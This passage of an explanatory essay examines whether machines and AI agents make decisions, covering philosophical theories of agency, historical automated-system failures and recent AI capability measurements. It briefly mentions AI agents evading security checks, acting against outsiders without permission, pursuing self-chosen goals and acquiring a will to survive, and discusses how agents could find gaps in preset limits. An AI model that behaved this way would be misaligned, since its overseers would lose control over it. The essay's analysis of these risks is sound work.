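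The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they can produce odd results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate a thermostat, but their scale would give it a 3 for efficacy because it has a minor effect on a physical environment, the same score as Claude and a higher one than AlphaGo. They describe the efficacy scale as a heuristic whose weightings may need adjusting. They also stress that a system's profile can change when developers give the same model new tools, so a rating applies only to a particular deployment.

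Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy in his sense depends partly on who starts the activity, so ChatGPT lacks even the minimal form because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. He also counts planning as a sign of agency only if the system learned how its actions lead to later benefits. A traditional chess program's planning doesn't count, even if it looks ten moves ahead, because programmers built in the method, whereas the planning of a program that learned by playing could count even if it made exactly the same moves.

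### Acting for reasons

Dung's last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. Whether a trained program has this ability depends partly on the training method. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a program until its outputs match the correct answers in a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and the algorithm strengthens those that lead to reward. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. Both methods teach a program to respond selectively to its inputs, but reinforcement learning also adjusts the program according to what its outputs make possible later, such as the attack that follows from giving up a pawn in chess. Developers of current AI agents typically use both methods, training a model to predict text and then rewarding it for completing tasks.

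Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, thinks it is reasonable to say that programs act for reasons if they learn from rewards and use a model of their environment to search ahead. Such a program represents the fact that a move leads to a position to which it assigns a high value, and it makes the move on that basis. That fact is roughly a reason for the move, because it counts in favour of the move given the program's goal.

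Dung replies that this only shows that the program calculates the value of outcomes. Parts of the human brain do similar calculations to control movement, and people cannot reflect on those calculations or treat them as their reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise, and if it can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could qualify in less demanding ways.

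The chess program does not meet Dung's standard, because it can reject a move only by giving it a lower score. The AI agent is harder to judge, because it can justify choosing the 9:15 train and withdraw that justification when the user points out a mistake. This looks like reflection, but the justification may be plausible text that played no part in the choice. Determining whether it did would require evidence about the model's internal workings.

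The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI systems are a new form of agency rather than a new form of intelligence, because they can act successfully in the world without understanding what they are doing. On his view, a machine that has only minimal reasons for what it does may still be acting. Critics who call AI glorified autocomplete may be right about its intelligence but wrong to conclude that it is only a tool.

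### Why consciousness is mostly beside the point

Something that feels nothing can meet most of these criteria. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only inputs and outputs, and Kenton and colleagues consider how a system's behaviour changes when the effects of that behaviour change. Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium as their standard example of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly say that an AI agent need not have mental states like a person's, since a robot can find its way across a room without humanlike beliefs about the room.

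A practical reason for leaving consciousness out is that researchers have no agreed way to find out whether a program experiences anything, but they can change its surroundings and record whether it still pursues its goal.

Acting for reasons is the most likely exception, because people often make a reason their own by consciously thinking of it. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of his account and acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether intentional agency is possible without it. If it is impossible, an unconscious AI agent cannot act for reasons in his sense, though it could still keep trying different routes until it got past a security check.

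### Whether AI is the first technology to decide

The homing torpedo refutes Harari's claim on the feedback test and on the intentional stance, since a ship's captain does best to assume that it is trying to hit him. It does not refute the claim on the causal test, because if someone crossed its steering cables, it would turn away from every ship and never correct itself. Samuel's checkers program would pass the causal test while it was learning, because a change in what wins games would change its weights. AI may therefore be the first technology to decide in this sense, but if so, it first did so in the 1950s, and historians may yet find an earlier controller that passes. Samuel's program also searched ahead, so much the same conclusion holds on Butlin's test.

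The claim about deciding is false on the biological criteria because today's AI does not meet them. Sheepdogs and yeast do, so if living things count as technology, people were using agents thousands of years before they built computers. Under the graded accounts, the claim can't be judged until somebody specifies a level. Harari could instead defend a claim about range, since torpedoes and chess programs each work in a single domain and AI agents work in many.

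| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent | "AI is the first technology to decide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, loosely | Yes | False |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes | False |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if it adjusts during the errand | Undetermined; true if no earlier controller passes |
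| Maintains itself and has its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | False |
| Learns from reward and searches ahead (Butlin) | No | Only if it learned from reward | Depends on whether it searches ahead with a model | Undetermined; true if no earlier machine passes |
| Reflects on its own reasons (Dung) | No | No | Undetermined | Undetermined |

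## Whether artifacts have always acted

Most of the tests for agency described so far require something of the machine itself, such as correcting its errors or adapting when its actions have different effects. Actor-network theory, which the French scholars Bruno Latour and Michel Callon developed with several colleagues in Paris in the 1980s, requires only that a thing make a difference to what happens. By that standard, hinges and speed bumps act, and so did the first stone tools. If this is the right way to think about action, no tool was ever passive, and Harari's contrast between passive tools and active AI fails even without the example of the homing torpedo.

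### One vocabulary for people and things

Actor-network theorists call anything that acts an "actant", and by acting they mean making a difference to a course of action. They took the word from semiotics, the study of signs, where it covers whatever does something in a story, including a magic ring or a storm. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) recommends finding out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were not there.

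Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, states the rule that goes with this definition, which he calls generalised symmetry. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that researchers should explain the beliefs scientists accept and the beliefs they reject in the same terms. Callon extends this idea to people and things. A sociologist may choose any vocabulary, but she must use the same one for people, nature and machines. If she says that fishermen negotiated, she must be willing to say the same of shellfish.

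Callon tells his readers not to take this to mean that shellfish have intentions. It doesn't matter to him whether scallops behave as they do because of their genes or a divine plan. Material agency, the claim that things act as well as people, is a claim about effects.

Latour treated things this way because sociologists had tried to explain social order by norms and relationships alone, and he thought these were too weak to keep people in line. He compared what their explanations lacked to the "missing mass" that physicists look for in the universe, and expected sociologists to find it in everyday objects.

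### The door-closer and the speed bump

Latour's main example is a door at a research centre in Paris. One freezing February, a handwritten notice said that the "groom", the automatic door-closer, was on strike. Latour asks what work the door's parts do. Without a door, anyone entering would have to knock a hole in the wall and rebuild it afterwards. With hinges, a gentle push is enough, but visitors forget to close the door, so the centre has to train every visitor, hire a porter or install a machine.

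A porter costs money and may wander off. A strong spring closes the door every time, but it slams in the faces of people who don't know to go through quickly. A hydraulic piston closes the door slowly, using energy from each person who pushes it open, but Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough to get in.

Latour calls the transfer of work to a thing "delegation". He calls the behaviour that the thing then imposes on people "prescription", a term he takes from his colleague Madeleine Akrich. A speed bump involves both. A road authority that wants drivers to slow down could post a police officer, put up a sign or install a mechanical figure that waves a red flag, like one that Latour passed on a motorway and at first took for a man. It could also build a bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. A driver who ignores the bump, unlike one who ignores the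 sign, will wreck his suspension.

The examples are good evidence against the third proposition of the instrumental view, that technology is neutral. The door-closer keeps out frail visitors even if everyone who runs the building wants to welcome them. But the examples don't show that the door-closer or the speed bump selects anything, since each does the same thing to everyone.

### The gun and the gunman

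Latour's best-known example concerns who does the killing when someone fires a gun. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), starts from two American slogans. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, a view on which the gun turns a good citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association says that people kill people, a view on which the gun only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway.

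Latour imagines an angry person who wants revenge but is too weak to take it, so she picks up a gun. If she then does what she had intended, the gun was only a tool. If the gun's purpose replaces hers, she has become the instrument. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the two together acquire a new goal. She had wanted only to injure someone, but with the gun in her hand she wants to kill. He concludes that the actor is the combination of citizen and gun, the "citizen-gun", rather than either one alone, and that the two must share responsibility.

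The chapter has no data on how often guns change people's goals, though researchers could study this by comparing what people do in similar quarrels with and without a gun to hand. Such a comparison could not show that the actor is the combination of person and gun rather than the person, because that is a choice about how to describe the event. The conclusion about responsibility is also doubtful. A court can ask the gunman for his reasons and punish him, or hold the seller liable, but it can't hold the gun to account, even by destroying it.

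Latour also uses the example to reject the two main views about technology and control, which he calls symmetrical myths. The myth of the "Neutral Tool" under complete human command is the instrumental view. The myth of the "Autonomous Destiny" that nobody can master resembles the autonomous technology thesis, although Latour's target in the chapter is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought people were deluded to believe they could master technology. In his earlier essay, Latour dismissed the self-driven artifact as a cliché of moralists who "have never noticed the throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive". This is a fair point about AI agents, which would stop working if technicians stopped maintaining the data centres. However, the autonomous technology thesis denies that those technicians are free to stop, and Latour's point doesn't settle whether they are.

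### Scallops and a bubble chamber

Callon's example is about scallops in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss how to increase scallop production, since stocks were falling. Three researchers had seen Japanese breeders protect scallop larvae by letting them anchor to collectors, which are net bags hung on lines in the sea. They wanted to do the same in St Brieuc Bay, but the bay had a different species and nobody knew whether its larvae would anchor.

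Callon describes the project as a series of negotiations in which fishermen, scientific colleagues and larvae all had to accept the roles that the researchers gave them. The researchers won over the fishermen's representatives with graphs of the falling stock. To get the larvae to anchor, they looked for places with weak currents and tried different materials for the collectors. About a hundred larvae anchored, and at a meeting in November 1974 the researchers' colleagues accepted that the species anchors. In later years, however, the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the researchers had set aside to restock the bay. Callon calls both events dissidence.

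A historian who credited only the researchers could not explain why the same people, using the same method, succeeded once and then failed. But the researchers' response to the failures undermines the symmetry between the larvae and the fishermen. They launched a campaign to inform and educate the fishermen, who could be given reasons to wait. The researchers could influence the larvae only by changing their surroundings, which they did by modifying the collectors.

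Andrew Pickering's *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) preserves this difference while still crediting things with agency. He calls scientific work a "dance of agency", in which scientists build an apparatus, stand back to see what it does, and then adjust the apparatus or their own plans when it resists them. One of his cases is the American physicist Donald Glaser, who in the early 1950s invented the bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. Glaser hoped to use it to study cosmic rays in a small laboratory. But cosmic rays arrive unpredictably, and he could not get them to trigger the chamber as they triggered an older detector, the cloud chamber. He eventually took it to particle accelerators and joined the large-scale physics he had wanted to avoid. The chamber's behaviour changed Glaser's goals, but Pickering insists that the chamber had no goals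 of its own.

### The argument against AI's novelty

The case that actor-network theory makes against Harari can be put in four steps:

1. Anything that makes a difference to a course of action acts.
2. Artifacts have made such differences for as long as people have used them.
3. Decisions have therefore always been distributed among people and things.
4. AI is therefore not the first technology to act, and people never decided alone.

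Hardly anyone would deny the second step. The first is a definition, and its supporters claim little more for it. Callon writes that an observer could choose any number of vocabularies and that his is no more valid than the others. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, likewise describes the approach as a method for learning from the people and things under study rather than as a theory of society. Choosing one way to describe events doesn't prove another wrong, so Harari could reserve "act" for things that pursue goals, accept everything Latour says about hinges, and still call AI new.

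The third step is ambiguous, because saying that decisions are distributed could mean either that things affect what people decide or that things make some of the decisions. A speed bump affects the driver's decision by making it uncomfortable to drive fast, but the driver decides whether to brake. Harari's first premise, that no earlier technology made decisions, concerns the second sense, so neither the speed bump nor the door-closer counts against it.

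Latour's argument is stronger against Harari's claim that, because of AI, people no longer make decisions alone, which implies that they once did. If Latour is right about the gun, Harari's knife also has some influence on whether its holder cuts salad or stabs someone. AI would then have increased an influence that things already had on human decisions, and Harari would have to show that the increase is large enough to matter.

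### The dispute with Collins and Yearley

In *Epistemological chicken*, Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) attacked the accounts of both the scallops and the door-closer. The title refers to the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. They thought sociologists of science were similarly competing to hold the most radical position, and that the latest such position was to treat people and things alike.

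Their main objection was about evidence. A sociologist who follows Bloor can leave nature aside and ask how scientists came to believe what they did. Callon brings the scallops back into the explanation, so a sociologist without training in marine biology has to take the marine biologists' word for what the scallops did. A method that looked radical therefore returns authority to the scientists. Latour measures what a door-closer does by imagining the world without it. This method has a related weakness, because it requires either engineering knowledge or guesswork. Latour acknowledged in a note that Collins had pointed out its dangers, and said he used it only as an outline.

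In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) replied to the charge that they were bringing back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that machines determine how people live. They argued that their critics assumed every explanation must credit either nature or society, so that giving more credit to one meant giving less to the other. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to draw the line between the two.

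The reply is effective against the charge of determinism. Latour's essay on the door-closer calls it equally absurd to deduce people's behaviour from their machines and to deduce the machines from the people. The reply is weaker on evidence, because sociologists still depend on someone to tell them whether the larvae anchored, however they think of nature and society. Twenty-six years later, in the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins blamed the theory's popularity for what he saw as the intellectual decline of science and technology studies.

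The same problem of evidence arises with AI. When Harari told his audience at Davos that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, he spoke for systems that most of his listeners could not examine. Callon's study suggests asking who speaks for a silent thing and how many cases the speaker has seen. The three researchers spoke for every scallop in the bay after counting about a hundred larvae, and later trials contradicted them. A laboratory could make the same mistake by generalising about a model's behaviour from a few test runs.

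### Who finds the way round an obstacle

The more serious difficulty is that a notion of action broad enough to include speed bumps is not enough to explain how a system that plans is different. Latour imagines giving the flag-waving figure electronic eyes, so that it waves only when a car approaches and waves faster if the driver doesn't slow down. By the feedback test, this would turn a mere mechanism into something with a purpose, but Latour treats it as another way to delegate the same task.

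His own examples suggest how to describe the difference, however. He says that every part of a device counters some way people might defeat its purpose. In Berlin, tenants kept forgetting to lock the front door behind them, so blacksmiths made a key with two identical ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant has to push the key through the lock and can pull it out on the other side only after locking up again. The key had no hole for a key ring and its sharp ends tore people's pockets, so the blacksmiths designed a special holder. A tenant could still defeat the lock by turning the key while the door stood open. The key changes what tenants do, but a person has to work out how to fix its flaws.

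An AI agent can find some of the remedies itself. When a train is full, for example, it can check whether a coach goes to the same town. Latour describes tool use as a detour, in which someone meets an obstacle and picks up something to get past it. In one of his examples, a chimpanzee wants a banana, finds that its stick is too blunt, and sharpens the stick first. An AI agent can be the tool its user picks up while also picking up tools of its own, such as a search engine or a program it has just written. Actor-network theorists can describe this difference between the agent and the stick, but their definition of an actant gives them no reason to look for it.

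They could reply that the agent finds nothing alone, because it needs the developer's training, the railway's website and the bank's payment system. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* makes the same point about aircraft: "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." The reply is useful for controlling an agent, because cutting off its access to payments may be easier than retraining the model. But whoever cuts off the payments also needs to know whether the agent will try another way to pay, and a list of everything involved in the booking doesn't show that.

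Such a list also leaves open who should answer for a mistake. *What has become of critique?*, a defence of more traditional sociology, argues that Latour and his allies gave up criticism too hastily in favour of value-neutral description. If an agent books the wrong train, the user's vague request, the model's error and the railway's confusing website may all have made a difference, but the passenger still needs to know which company owes her a refund.

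## Machines that made decisions before AI

Engineers have built machines that select among actions since the eighteenth century. By the twenty-first century, some of those selections had killed people or lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and official inquiries had examined several of the worst failures. The inquiry reports are better evidence about delegated decisions than imagined examples involving doors or knives, because they record who set the goal, what the machine could do and who tried to stop it.

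### The governor

James Watt began fitting centrifugal governors to his steam engines in the late 1780s. In each governor, two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve a little, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve.

Suppose a mill owner wants the engine to run at 60 revolutions per minute (rpm). An engineer adjusts the linkage so that the valve is half open at that speed and opens 5 percentage points further for each rpm the engine loses. At *n* rpm, the valve's opening in per cent is

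*v* = 50 + 5(60 − *n*)

The owner then connects more looms, and the engine needs 70% steam to drive them, so it slows down. At 58 rpm the valve is 60% open, which isn't enough, and the engine slows further. At 56 rpm the opening reaches 50 + 5 × 4 = 70%, and the engine stays at that speed while the extra looms are connected.

The engine never gets back to 60 rpm, because this linkage holds the valve further open only while the engine runs slow. For that reason, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called such devices "moderators" in *On Governors* (1868). A true governor, in his terms, keeps moving the valve until no error remains. A stronger linkage would reduce the error, and at 20 points per rpm the engine would settle at 59 rpm. But Maxwell warned that if the correction is made too strong, the machine generally begins to jerk back and forth, and he reported that an adjustable governor built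 by Fleeming Jenkin had done this.

Watt's governor adjusts the steam valve without an attendant, from fully open at 50 rpm to closed at 70 rpm. It cannot set its own target speed. The owner can change the target by having the linkage adjusted, and anyone in the engine room can shut off the steam by hand. The governor responds only to the speed of its own balls. If the belt that drives them breaks, they drop as though the engine had stalled, and the valve opens fully while the engine races.

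### Autopilots and homing torpedoes

The American aviator Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic pilot near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto the wing. A spinning gyroscope keeps its axis steady as the aircraft tilts around it. Sperry's device measured the tilt against the gyroscope and moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level. Sperry had chosen level flight as the goal, and he could take back the controls at any time.

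Germany and the United States both brought acoustic homing torpedoes into service in 1943. Nobody could recall these torpedoes once they were fired, and they followed a fixed rule of steering towards noise, whether or not it came from a ship. Allied ships learned to tow noisemakers to draw them away. German crews had to dive and keep silent after firing, in case the torpedo turned back towards them. A torpedo following its rule could therefore hit a different target from the one the officer who fired it had intended.

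### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons, and each interceptor steers itself to its target. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system can launch unless the crew intervenes. Writing for the think tank CNAS in 2017, the psychologist John Hawley, who first encountered the Patriot in the late 1970s, called it one of the first American tactical weapons to employ "lethal autonomy" in combat.

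During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the U.S. Army (2004) acknowledged three deaths. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them.

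The battery also sent the aircraft a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that they had complied with the rules of engagement, but that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

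A person therefore made the final decision to shoot down the Tornado, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of aircraft. A minute gives a crew little chance to catch an error if the screen shows only the classification they are supposed to check.

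The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but called the system's operating philosophy a poor match for the war. Its largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000, it would flag about four friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

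The friendly-fire rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per engagement or per sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put it at 18% of engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft out of eleven targets. Per sortie, the rate was two in 41,000, or about 0.005%. The per-sortie rate measures how dangerous it was for a pilot to fly near the batteries, but the per-engagement rate is the relevant one for a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm.

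### Credit scores and Robodebt

Lenders began handing loan decisions to formulas in the late 1950s, when the American company Fair, Isaac sold its first scorecards. A scorecard adds up points for facts about an applicant, and the lender approves anyone above a cut-off. Suppose that owning a home adds 40 points, five years in one job adds 30, a missed payment subtracts 50, and the cut-off is 60. A homeowner who has been in one job for five years scores 70 and gets the loan. If she has also missed a payment, she scores 20 and is refused.

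In credit scoring, statisticians calculate the points from how earlier borrowers repaid, and the lender sets the cut-off. The formula can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to an employee, who can overrule the result. A computer applies the formula in a fraction of a second, and the applicant then has weeks to complain. The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the credit file. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that about one consumer in five had an error in at least one credit report that was later corrected. For about one consumer in twenty, the correction raised the score enough that a loan might become cheaper.

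Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, used an even simpler formula. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, Robodebt divided the annual income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to find overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry.

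In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights. The formula therefore treats her as having hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in all, and calculates a debt that she doesn't owe. The error comes from assuming that people earn the same amount all year, which is often false for people who need benefits for part of it.

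By late 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Recipients could dispute a debt, but many had to find payslips from years earlier. Officials and ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, APRA notes, but the government kept it going until November 2019. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry called it a failure of public administration, which is fair, since the formula worked exactly as the department had specified.

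### Automated trading

In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close, with much of the drop coming within minutes, then recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, focuses on an investment firm that wanted to protect itself against a falling market by selling 75,000 futures contracts. These contracts are bets on the future level of a share index. The firm used a program that sold them at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

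The rule rests on the assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program's target for the next minute is to sell 1,800. But if high-speed traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, although nobody new wants to buy. Something like this happened on 6 May, when high-frequency trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

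No human trader could have worked out what was happening in 14 seconds, but the exchange's automatic "stop logic" paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that its markets had functioned properly and its automatic controls had worked as designed. Both statements may be true, because a crash can result from several programs that each follow their rules correctly. Some of the programs' inputs were also deceptive orders. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he intended to cancel, a practice prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

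On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of old code on one of its servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's settled order against the firm, explains how. Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. For an order of 1,000 shares it might send ten orders of 100, and then a counter would stop it. Knight had stopped using one version of this software in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old version still worked.

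In July 2012 a technician copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code. That code had no working counter and so kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Knight's staff could intervene, but they didn't know what was wrong. Knight's systems had sent employees 97 e-mails about the error before trading began, but nobody had acted on them. While the orders were going out, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code as well. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving this software and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It fined the firm $12 million,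 as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle more like the older models. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

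MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. They also criticised Boeing for relying on one sensor, for its assumptions about how pilots would respond, and for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

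The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They used two cut-out switches to turn off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 also used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. After the motor regained power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. An off switch was not enough, because the crew also needed a way to fly the aircraft with the system off.

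### Rules, inputs and speed

| Machine | Who set its goal | What it selected | Chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Mill owner | Valve opening | At any time |
| Sperry's autopilot | Pilot | Movements of the control surfaces | At any time |
| Homing torpedo | Navy and its designers | Course | None after launch |
| Patriot | US Army | Classification and, in automatic mode, launch | About a minute for the Tornado |
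| Credit score | Lender | Approval or refusal | Weeks |
| Robodebt | Government department | Debts | Years |
| Selling program, 2010 | Investment firm | Size and timing of sales | Minutes, but seconds at the worst point |
| Knight's software | Broker | Orders sent to the market | 45 minutes, without a diagnosis |
| MCAS | Boeing | Movements of the tail | Seconds between activations |

People have therefore long delegated decisions over life and money to machines, at least in the weaker senses of "decide". But none of these machines devised a plan. Their failures came from fixed rules that people applied in the wrong conditions and from missing or false inputs, often after an organisation had ignored warnings. MCAS repeated one movement in response to one reading, although it most resembled an opponent because it pushed the nose down each time the pilots raised it. It could not look for a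 way round the cut-out switches, and once the earlier Lion Air crew had used them, it could no longer move the tail.

One objection is that the absence of a plan hardly matters if the machine is too fast to stop. The SEC's order against Knight says that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Wiener made much the same argument in 1960, warning that people might not understand a machine until it had finished its task. The Patriot crew had only a minute, while Knight's employees had 45 minutes and an off switch but did things in that time that made the problem worse. On this view, people had lost effective control of their fastest machines before anyone built an AI agent.

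The objection is right about supervision during the event, but people can also set limits in advance that work at the machine's speed, such as the exchange's five-second pause. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, and a similar limit on the whole firm could have stopped the orders long before the losses reached $460 million. Robodebt also shows that time alone does not produce control. Its formula sent out letters slowly enough to allow years of public argument, but the government still persisted.

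Limits set in advance, however, cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. Knight had a control that capped the price of certain orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss because they had arrived before the market opened. The faulty code passed through this gap by accident. A system that searches for ways to reach its goal might find such a gap whenever one exists, so limits that were good enough for Knight's software might not be enough for an AI agent.

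## What present AI systems do on their own

An AI agent can look for a way round an obstacle, which Knight's trading software could not do. By late 2026, researchers had tested agents on long software tasks and unsolved problems in mathematics, and investigators had examined two incidents in which agents acted against outsiders without permission. These tests and incidents bear on Harari's second premise, that AI makes decisions and produces ideas.

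"Making decisions" covers at least three abilities: choosing means, subgoals and final goals. Suppose a user asks an agent to get her to Leeds by noon for under £50. The agent chooses means when it picks one train over another, which is the only kind of choice the homing torpedo makes. It chooses a subgoal if it first seeks a refund on an unused ticket to pay for a faster train. It would choose a final goal, as Harari's knife would, if it dropped the errand to pursue something that neither the user nor the developer had asked for.

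An agent should abandon a subgoal that is no longer useful, as Kenton and colleagues' mouse did. For example, an agent that finds a fast train for £30 should stop pursuing the refund.

### How long agents work without help

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress, METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

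*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. These estimates seem fairly robust, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a revised set of tasks and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's later finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it is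 unclear how far the trend has gone since.

A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish much sooner than the expert would, so the figure doesn't mean that the model ran unattended for 16 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure final goals, because METR sets every task and decides what counts as success.

Agents need more help in ordinary work than these tests might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents over six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers may have intervened in some cases because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering.

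### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether AI produces ideas, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language such as Lean. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open, and Bloom picked the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting.

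Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, each of which had one attempt at each of 68 problems. The models had no internet access, and each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, proving one conjecture and finding a counterexample to the other, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the total rose to five. The original run and the extra attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at other problems on the list produced no solution.

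Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 between them by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. The two counts measure different things because OpenAI was not bound by Epoch's limits on money and time.

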